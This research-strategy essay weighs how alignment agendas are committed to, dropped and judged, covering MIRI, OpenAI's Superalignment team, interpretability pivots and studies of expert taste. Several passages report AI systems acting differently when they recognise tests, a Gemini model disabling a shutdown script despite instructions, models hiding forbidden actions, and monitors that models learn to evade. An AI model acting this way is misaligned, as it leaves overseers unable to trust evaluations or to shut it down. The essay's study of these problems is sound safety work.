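The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter, MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI had considered refocusing the team or keeping it as a separate group with its own funding. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. The decision process and then the search for grants and jobs had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year.

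The break may have helped in one respect. A reader of the newsletter who was helping the team find a new home at first thought dropping the team was a really bad move, but after talking to the researchers decided they would be better off somewhere that believed in their work and let them set their own agendas and budget.

By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The organisation has since grown to pursue its new purpose. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was a bestseller. MIRI (2025) described a communications team of about seven people and a governance team that drafts international agreements, and said it still supports "a small amount" of its own alignment research. It assigned $2.3 million of its 2026 budget of about $8 million to research, which is largely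 governance work.

MIRI was unsure whether the people who used to fund its mathematics would also fund its political work. In December 2025 it raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it had hoped for. But MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports another $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. MIRI's reserves have roughly tripled, so it can afford to continue for several years with another concentrated bet, this time on a political outcome.

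### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over those four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

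The plan was to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. It had three steps:

1. Find a way to train such a system on tasks that people can't easily judge, by having other AIs help with the evaluation and by studying how models generalise from tasks people can judge.
2. Check the result, with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network.
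3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet". According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of the company's previous alignment team had joined. Other teams continued to work on the safety of current products, but OpenAI's effort on superintelligence was highly concentrated. The three steps were also parts of a single plan, which needed all of them to succeed.

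The team bet on experiments deliberately. Before joining it, Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and that progress in alignment would probably come the same way. He was very sceptical of Paul Christiano's mathematical approach, which ARC still pursues.

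### How Superalignment ended

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune report by Kahn (2024), about half a dozen people who knew the team's work said it had never received anything close to the promised share, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

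Nobody had defined the promise precisely. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little until the fourth year. In practice the team competed for computing power in the company's regular budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win that competition, and he stopped working at OpenAI after taking part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. One source said the shortage had begun earlier.

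OpenAI had therefore announced a commitment without binding itself to it. A fixed yearly allocation that someone outside management could check would have been much harder to abandon.

After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more work on models under development and less on theoretical approaches to future ones. The change was partly a judgement about what kind of research is useful. But neither cited any result that counted against the team's plan, and in December 2023 the team had published a fairly encouraging result from using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

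Work on the main idea continued. Leike moved to Anthropic the same month to keep working on supervising stronger models and automating alignment research. In the same line of work, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for better training methods, and Resolution also relies on automated research. But the team of specialists disappeared, and so did its public deadline of July 2027.

### Abandoned or refuted

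People can abandon an agenda without refuting it. Refuting it requires showing that the method can't work or that an assumption it depends on is false. Scientists at Los Alamos refuted the plutonium gun when they measured how fast their plutonium fissioned, and after that nobody had a reason to build one. Neither MIRI nor OpenAI reported a comparable result.

| Why people stopped | Example | Who else should stop |
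|---|---|---|
| The method cannot work | Plutonium gun | Everyone |
| The team made slow progress for unknown reasons | MIRI's 2017 programme | Perhaps those who would try it the same way |
| Results would come too late | Agent foundations at MIRI | Those who expect the same deadline |
| The team lost its leaders and lacked computing power | Superalignment | Nobody, on these grounds alone |

The failure of the 2017 programme is some evidence against the theory behind it, and how much depends on how likely the team was to succeed if the theory was sound. Suppose the theory had a 30 per cent chance of being sound, and the team had a 20 per cent chance of showing this within three years if it was. Three years without success would then lower the theory's chance of being sound only to about 26 per cent. If the team's chance had instead been 80 per cent, the same failure would lower it to about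 8 per cent. MIRI thought the problem was very hard, which suggests that its failure was closer to the first case.

For agent foundations, the main change was that the expected deadline moved closer. Suppose the work needs another 20 years. Under the constant-hazard model used for the two agendas with different lags, it has a 63 per cent chance of finishing in time if the median deadline is 30 years away, but only 21 per cent if the median is 9 years, as in MIRI's poll. The closer deadline alone reduces the agenda's value by two thirds, even if nobody learns anything new about the mathematics. A MIRI staff member, replying to newsletter readers, said that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, though the staff member still thought it was good that the work existed.

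MIRI's new strategy ought to make long projects more attractive, because a government halt to AI development would give researchers the time that agent foundations seemed to lack. A reader of the newsletter asked why MIRI wouldn't want that research to be ready. A staff member replied that MIRI was still open to alignment projects that would be valuable during a halt.

Soares seems to expect less from extra time. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he argued that regulators wouldn't be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, and that a new theory would have to work on the first attempt that mattered. He concluded that people should stop building such systems and look for another route to a good future, such as uploading human minds to computers, rather than pause to do more alignment research. His argument is against relying on any alignment agenda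 under present conditions, so it gives no reason to prefer those MIRI didn't try.

When a well-known organisation abandons an agenda, others may easily mistake the decision for a refutation. One commenter on Bourgon's post predicted that MIRI would fail to gain much political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical research. It is hard to establish whether that happened, and a later review of *The Field of AI Alignment* mentions agent foundations among the approaches still growing.

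### Wentworth's selection argument

Researchers can also leave a problem individually, without any organisation deciding to drop it. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that this is how most of the field ended up working on easy problems instead of important ones. He compared these researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

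His main argument is about selection, and he illustrates it with two imagined newcomers to the field, Alice and Bob, who each have a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on AI debate and produces some small but tangible results. He feels that he is making progress, so he carries on. Funders keep supporting him because his results are visible and nobody can easily measure whether either project matters for human survival.

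A field can shift quickly toward tractable problems if people working on hard ones leave at a higher rate. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and tractable problems. If half of those on hard problems and a fifth of those on tractable ones leave each year, about 6 people remain on hard problems and 26 on tractable ones after three years. The share working on hard problems has then fallen from half to about a fifth, although nobody has learned that those problems matter less.

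Wentworth thought AI companies select in a similar way. In his view, an executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly and needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt the views of whichever expert makes speed look acceptable. Wentworth also thought many newcomers turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way into it, and find a justification afterwards. He blamed this on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs. He wanted the field to look for people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who would form a largely separate community.

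OpenAI's move to tight feedback loops is much what he would predict. MIRI fits his account less well. It resembles Alice, who also moved into technical governance, but it had the money to continue and stopped because of its own judgement.

### Whether tractable work is the right work

Wentworth conceded that, under his model, the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. He assumed that they mostly aren't and referred readers elsewhere for the arguments. His selection argument therefore can't show that the field has gone wrong, only that an agenda's popularity is poor evidence of its value, because people would gather on tractable problems whether or not they were the right ones.

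A critical review of Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* says that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation, because a researcher who can make progress on a moderately important problem may well do more good than one who makes none on the most important problem. The reviewer thinks most of the post amounts to a complaint that other researchers don't share Wentworth's taste for physics-style work. The reviewer also cites researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway.

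A more favourable reviewer found the account of how people turn away from hard problems insightful, but doubted that researchers must work directly on the central problem, since people with good judgement can also contribute by following their curiosity and trying to understand how these systems work.

The history of neural networks gives this reply some support. Reading digits on cheques was a tractable problem that looked remote from general intelligence, but the methods turned out to be very important. Many other tractable problems in AI did not lead to important advances, and researchers had time to work on them because they had no deadline.

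A field should probably give tractability a lot of weight when deciding where most of its researchers work, but low tractability is a bad reason to leave a hard problem with nobody working on it. The selection Wentworth describes doesn't stop when the right share of researchers is left on the problem, because newcomers who see no progress leave whether 50 others are working on it or none. A funder who wants to keep a few people there has to judge them by something other than visible results, such as whether they can explain exactly where earlier attempts failed.

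### What others can learn from a failure

Alice leaves with a much better understanding of why her problem is hard. If she doesn't write it down, the next newcomer will spend several months learning the same thing. The same loss happened on a larger scale at MIRI. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* called MIRI the largest group working purely on existential risk from AI, and MIRI had just decided to keep most of its results private. Critics have since complained that outsiders can't learn from its mistakes.

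The complaint is only partly fair. MIRI published much of its work on agent foundations, and it publicly admitted that its main programme had failed, which many organisations would have avoided doing. By 2018 researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere were following other approaches, and the details of MIRI's private work might have been of little use to them.

MIRI's 2020 account doesn't describe what the team built or where it got stuck, so anyone who wants to develop an alternative to gradient descent has to start without that knowledge. Successful papers don't explain why a line of work stalled, and in 2024 readers of MIRI's newsletter were still asking for a post-mortem on agent foundations. Outsiders know a good deal from Kahn's sources about how the Superalignment team lost its support, but much less about which of its experiments didn't work. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers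 did better when they changed course, because they published the negative results that had led them to do it.

Records save effort most obviously when several teams are trying to build the same system. Suppose there are ten ways to build it, only one works, and each team has time to try three. If two teams choose at random without knowing what the other tried, the chance that one of them succeeds is 51 per cent. If the second team knows what the first tried, the chance is 60 per cent. With three teams, the chance is 66 per cent without this knowledge and 90 per cent with it.

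A record of why an agenda failed is also useful to people working on other agendas. Suppose agendas A and B share an assumption that is 50 per cent likely to be true. Each has a 40 per cent chance of success if the assumption is true and none if it is false. Agenda C depends on a different assumption and has a 15 per cent chance of success. A fails, and the field has the resources to expand only B or C.

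If nobody knows why A failed, B's chance of success falls from 20 to 15 per cent, the same as C's, so the field has no reason to prefer either. If A's researchers can report whether the assumption was false, the field expands C when it was false and B when it was true. This raises the field's chance of success from 15 to about 24 per cent, with no extra research on B or C.

The report is worth this much only because the field had kept both B and C going. If B were the only alternative, the field would turn to it with or without the report, and the chance of success would be 15 per cent. Records and hedging therefore make each other more valuable. This is also why Soares's uncertainty matters to people outside MIRI. Someone else could try again if the team had carried out the plan badly, but a flaw in the theory would undermine every agenda that depends on it.

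Researchers have little incentive to write reports on dropped agendas, which take time and earn little credit. A funder could change that by paying for two or three more months at the end of a grant, on condition that the team describes what it tried, which assumptions it tested and why it stopped. Some of the details might help people build more capable AI, as MIRI feared. In 2018 MIRI mentioned the possibility of sharing particular findings only with other closed safety groups, and the team behind a failed programme could do the same.

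## How far early evidence can stand in for a late verdict

If alignment researchers could tell early which agendas were working, they would hardly have to choose between committing and hedging. They could start many agendas, watch them for a few months and move people to the ones that did well. How close they can come to this depends on how different sound and unsound agendas look early on.

Suppose an agenda has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, and sound agendas pass an early test 80 per cent of the time while unsound ones pass it 30 per cent of the time. A pass raises the agenda's chance to 40 per cent and a failure lowers it to 7 per cent, so either result gives a funder good reason to reassign researchers. If unsound agendas also pass 80 per cent of the time, the chance stays at 20 per cent whatever the result, however carefully researchers run the test.

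Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, have argued about early tests more openly than most of the field. Two leading teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have changed direction since 2024.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which record how strongly each neuron responds. Interpretability researchers first hoped to learn what each neuron does, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so the patterns overlap.

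A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. Its first half turns the activations x into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero. Its second half tries to rebuild the activations from the features. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. If all goes well, each feature corresponds to one concept that a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

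Many teams backed sparse autoencoders because success would have helped with almost everything else in interpretability. Researchers could have read any activation without deciding beforehand what to look for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped for something like a very accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings before models became overwhelmingly powerful. The method also passed its first test when researchers applied it to the largest models and nothing broke, and teams had two numbers they could steadily improve, error and sparsity.

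### What reconstruction scores could not show

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving those numbers. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal, and explained what they thought had gone wrong. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

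The team's autoencoders had improved, making smaller errors at a given sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been ideal but was never realistic. Nobody knew what a smaller but still substantial error meant, or how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

The team learned more from proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for goals nobody can test yet. Nanda and colleagues judge a proxy by whether success at it would make them think the goal was closer.

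For example, Nanda and colleagues had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one. It mostly didn't, though they mention a study in which sparse autoencoders were better at spotting personal data, except on English text alone. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget chosen knowledge. They were much more useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model, or internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person.

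These tasks let the team compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. A lower reconstruction error shows only that one autoencoder is better than another, but a funder needs to know whether autoencoders deserve more people than the alternatives. The team concluded that autoencoders were useful, but not enough to justify the field's investment, and cut back its own work on them. It doubts that it could have confidently reached this conclusion from reconstruction scores.

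The team now aims to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there are no promising results. People may follow their curiosity during that time, but must then show that their findings help with a proxy task. Nanda and colleagues recommend at most one extension. They accept longer periods for work with slower feedback, such as developing new network designs, and are happy for someone to spend each two-week period on a different approach to the same hard problem.

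### A misalignment rate that rose from 0 to 8 per cent

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic then used a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that is associated with a particular concept. Researchers usually find one by comparing activations on two sets of examples, here ones where the model suspects it is being tested and ones where it doesn't. They can then subtract the vector as the model runs to weaken the concept's influence. When Lindsey's team did this, the misalignment rate rose to about 8 per cent.

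The higher figure is also inconclusive. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being in a test, so the true rate could be higher. The vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case removing it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened but say researchers have to check for it. Still, the experiment showed that the original score largely measured test awareness, which is valuable to know for every agenda that relies on such scores, including deliberative alignment.

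Sparse autoencoders did not beat the simple steering vector at this task, although the DeepMind team would have expected them to make it easier. A reconstruction score would not have revealed this failure.

Early evidence can also make a model look worse than it is. DeepMind's researchers studied a case where Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Anyone who had used the original behaviour to judge an alignment method would have rated the method lower because of a badly worded prompt.

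Reconstruction can be a good training goal if researchers check separately that it leads to something useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in ordinary words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewarded only accurate reconstruction, but the descriptions also became more informative. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods, and AI agents that used the descriptions did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

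### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original aim of fully understanding neural networks around the time DeepMind's team gave it up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argued that the point of research is to make big bets with big payoffs, and that the payoff from full understanding is hard to beat. He granted that full understanding might not be possible.

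Gao expects full understanding to help most when outward behaviour can't answer a question, such as whether a model is only pretending to be aligned. He compares it to a debugger, which often shows programmers at once that several of their assumptions were wrong, whereas printing a few values at a time gives them a patchy and sometimes misleading picture.

Gao also wants knowledge that outlasts current models, since he expects human-level AI to look very different from them. Developers who know why an alignment method works can tell which changes are likely to break it, while those who found it by trial and error have no idea when it will stop working. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

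Gao thinks the ambitious work also gets good feedback. One test replaces a network's real activations with ones predicted from a written explanation and checks whether the network still performs well. Another disturbs everything outside the part of the network that supposedly does a task. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and gradually make them harder.

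A test on which every technique scores zero shows that there is plenty of room for improvement, but it can't help a funder choose between techniques, so the funder has to rely on weaker tests. Gao also sees a problem with incentives, because a paper that reaches a familiar result by a stricter standard looks no more impressive than the one before it. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

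His best evidence concerns circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. In 2022 researchers described the circuit that a small language model uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and the description left out another major type of component.

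In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) got much simpler circuits by training new models with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest ones. This left each neuron with only a few connections. On 20 simple tasks in Python code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

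One circuit, which closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies the type from the opening mark. The models still did the tasks when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside circuits like this at its average value, but performance collapsed when they removed the circuits.

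They also used a circuit to predict a mistake. A model that had to close nested lists counted brackets by averaging over the text so far, so a long list should dilute the count and mislead the model. Long lists did mislead it, and they also misled ordinary models of similar ability. DeepMind's team would accept a prediction like this as a proxy task, so the two camps disagree more about aims than about method.

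The results are still far from full understanding. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. At that rate, ten people would need about four years to cover 10,000 behaviours, even if none were harder than these. Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and will probably never match the leading models. Nobody has yet kept them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Early signs suggest that a sparse model can help explain an ordinary one, which would make the approach much more useful.

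One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is attainable, because no person could hold in their head all the detail that a large model has absorbed. Looking up the relevant detail for each question would not be enough, because the person could be sure of an answer only after ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. They could settle for answers that are probably right, but this is hard in practice because networks compensate when researchers switch parts of them off. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call this more modest aim ambitious.

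The objection seems right about certainty, but Gao's argument doesn't depend on it. With an explanation of most of what a model does, developers could still see that a method is about to fail. The same commenter wanted the field to pursue most of the ambitious agendas, because they seem likely to produce new tools and to carry over to very different systems.

### Whether anyone can plan a breakthrough

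Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the kind of reasoning behind DeepMind's pivot. In the discussion of the announcement, he argued that people who ask how their work will have an impact, and whether it will do so within ten years, steer themselves away from important scientific contributions. Newton, for example, could hardly have said how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had invented it.

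Ngo thought that much of a generation of safety researchers had settled for small improvements and no longer hoped to solve the problem. He later clarified that he mainly meant other parts of the field, which he considered less principled than pragmatic interpretability.

One participant replied that many people sincerely believe small improvements can reduce the risk substantially, and that the vast majority of progress happens this way. Another didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, and said a completely new way of thinking might achieve more or might waste a lot of time. A third pointed out that curiosity had also driven the AI research that created the danger.

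None of this is strong evidence. The example of Newton is subject to survivorship bias. Even if most progress is incremental, a few breakthroughs could still account for much of the value, as Karnofsky suspected was the case in philanthropy.

Nanda and colleagues accept that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration. Their team disagrees about how much of it to do, but agrees that ideally some of the field should do it, and they don't want reverse-engineering to stop. They argue that the next researcher choosing what to work on should probably be more pragmatic, because basic science is so appealing that too many researchers do it. Some of Gao's supporters likewise think pragmatic work is great and only want to keep the whole field from moving to it.

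Both camps favour a hedge but disagree about the proportions. Arb Research estimates that about three times as many people worked on reverse-engineering as on pragmatic interpretability in 2025. That makes the case for moving some people to pragmatic work at that time plausible, though Nanda and colleagues admit they find it hard to tell whether ambitious work was overcrowded.

### Another pivot, and better news about neurons

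In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research that describes models at other levels of detail.

Lindsey attributes the change mainly to new needs. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only a model's written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These are good reasons to put more people on urgent work, but not evidence that full understanding is out of reach.

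In the same few months, the outlook for full understanding improved. The case against studying individual neurons had looked overwhelming in 2023. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't think of any explanation for it. OpenAI researchers found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

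Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field misread such evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity, taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He also made ordinary improvements to the design of the image model whose last layer had seemed hopelessly tangled, and retrained it. In the retrained model, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, whereas earlier researchers had found almost none that were.

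Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Newsroom America reports that AI researchers responded with both praise and scepticism. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), finds that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Cammarata co-wrote it, so it adds little independent support.

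*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a group at Anthropic, examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Although the topics differ, the neuron has the same effect in both cases, making the model more likely to write "John". In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Each fact was spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it.

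If these findings hold up, they help Gao's side, because researchers could study a network directly instead of first training another one to untangle it. They also suggest that much of the investment in sparse autoencoders rested on a doubtful assumption, that networks are too tangled to read directly. But knowing what each neuron does is much less than knowing how millions of them together produce, say, a plan to deceive someone.

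The episode also suggests that early evidence can mislead. Anyone who tried neurons briefly in 2023 would have had good reason to drop them, but the poor scores seem to have been due to the available tools at least as much as to the neurons themselves. New research agendas generally have poor tools, so this kind of mistake could be common.

### When researchers aim at the measure

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a lie only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie.

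Sound agendas pass the early test described above 80 per cent of the time, and unsound ones 30 per cent. If an agenda has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, a pass raises that chance to 40 per cent. But if researchers learn what the test rewards, and unsound agendas come to pass 70 per cent of the time, a pass raises it only to 22 per cent. Scores would then be higher across the field, but a funder could learn much less from them.

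Picking the highest score causes a similar problem even if nobody is gaming the test. Suppose the agendas' true quality and the test's random error are both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the top scorer's lead over the typical agenda is then luck. If the error has three times the spread of the real differences, nine tenths of the lead is luck. A funder who moves everyone to the current leader will often do so for no good reason.

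One commenter who supported Gao argued that many pragmatic interpretability methods find a signal inside a model and then optimise against it, which encourages the model to hide what the signal detects. Developers can slow this down by using the signal only to choose between methods, never training on it directly. The commenter expected full understanding to hold up better under this pressure because it would let developers correct a problem at its source.

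Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to keep asking how a proxy could fail to track the real goal, to try it on different data, and to replace it when it no longer fits. Lindsey's group at Anthropic explored freely and found objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. This approach gives researchers fewer chances to fit their work to the test, but choosing what to explore takes good judgement, and Nanda and colleagues doubt that many other teams could safely copy it.

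### The bias against slow agendas

Short trials favour agendas that produce something quickly. Suppose a sound but slow agenda has a 10 per cent chance of producing a promising result in any two weeks, and a sound and quick one has a 60 per cent chance. A funder who gives each agenda a two-week trial and one two-week extension, then stops those with no promising result, would end 81 per cent of the sound slow agendas and 16 per cent of the sound quick ones. Wentworth argues that researchers drift towards tractable problems, which has the same effect without a formal rule.

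A lack of early signs of life is also very weak evidence against a slow agenda. If 5 per cent of unsound slow agendas show such signs within two weeks, seeing none in that time lowers the chance that a slow agenda is sound only from 20 to 19 per cent. If 10 per cent of unsound quick agendas show them, seeing none lowers the chance that a quick agenda is sound from 20 to 10 per cent. The same rule is therefore reasonable for quick agendas but nearly arbitrary for slow ones.

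DeepMind's team applies its two-week target to directions within a project, where people can try another approach to the same problem. A funder would be wrong to apply the target to whole agendas. The supporter of Gao who worried about hidden signals thought an agenda should count as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. Almost no proxy task available today could rule out that possibility.

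A better approach is to ask each agenda's researchers beforehand what they would expect to see after six months or two years if they were right, but not if they were wrong. For a theory group, this might be a proof of a particular lemma. For an ambitious interpretability team, it might be a correct prediction of an unknown failure, like the one about long lists. Researchers can choose milestones they know they will reach, so someone outside the agenda should help choose them.

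### How well experts pick winners

Where no good measurement exists, funders rely on the judgement of experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could match that judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

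Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experts would agree with that researcher on 77 per cent of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's ranking on 60 per cent, and the other 18 models did no better than chance.

A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so one of 19 models might well reach 60 by luck. However, Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, and from 46 to 58 per cent in the version of the test where it scored one proposal at a time. Luck explains these gains less easily, and no other model improved in both versions. AI labour can shorten the wait for results, but it does not yet seem to help much with choosing which proposals to pursue.

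The human results are more worrying for a funder. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better in only 53 per cent of all comparisons, hardly more than chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

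The test probably understates what careful people can do. A commenter on the announcement, *TASTE: can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?*, calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 used little text for its reasoning and couldn't search the web. Real reviewers take longer, and they can also ask the applicants questions and look at their earlier work.

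The larger limitation is that agreement with experts is only a proxy for whether a proposal works. Nobody carried out the proposals, and researchers who share the same tastes could agree and still be wrong. *TastyBench* describes a different test, predicting how quickly papers will gain citations. Models did badly at this as well, and *TastyBench* suggests that citations are a flawed measure. In a field where many people follow the same fashions, citations could easily favor the agendas that already have the most people.

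Low agreement doesn't mean that the experts know nothing. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q, two experts agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53 per cent then corresponds to q = 0.62, and agreement of 77 per cent to q = 0.87. Both figures are too high if the experts share their mistakes.

How a funder should divide people between agendas depends partly on how reliably an expert can pick the sound one. Suppose exactly one of two agendas is sound. If the expert picks it 62 per cent of the time, putting everyone on the expert's choice is better than an even split only if an agenda loses more than 38 per cent of its chance of success when half its people leave. If the expert is right 87 per cent of the time, a loss of more than 13 per cent is enough. If the judge is an AI model that does no better than chance,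 the funder should put everyone on one agenda only if halving its staff would cut its chance of success by more than half, as can happen when an agenda needs a critical mass of people.
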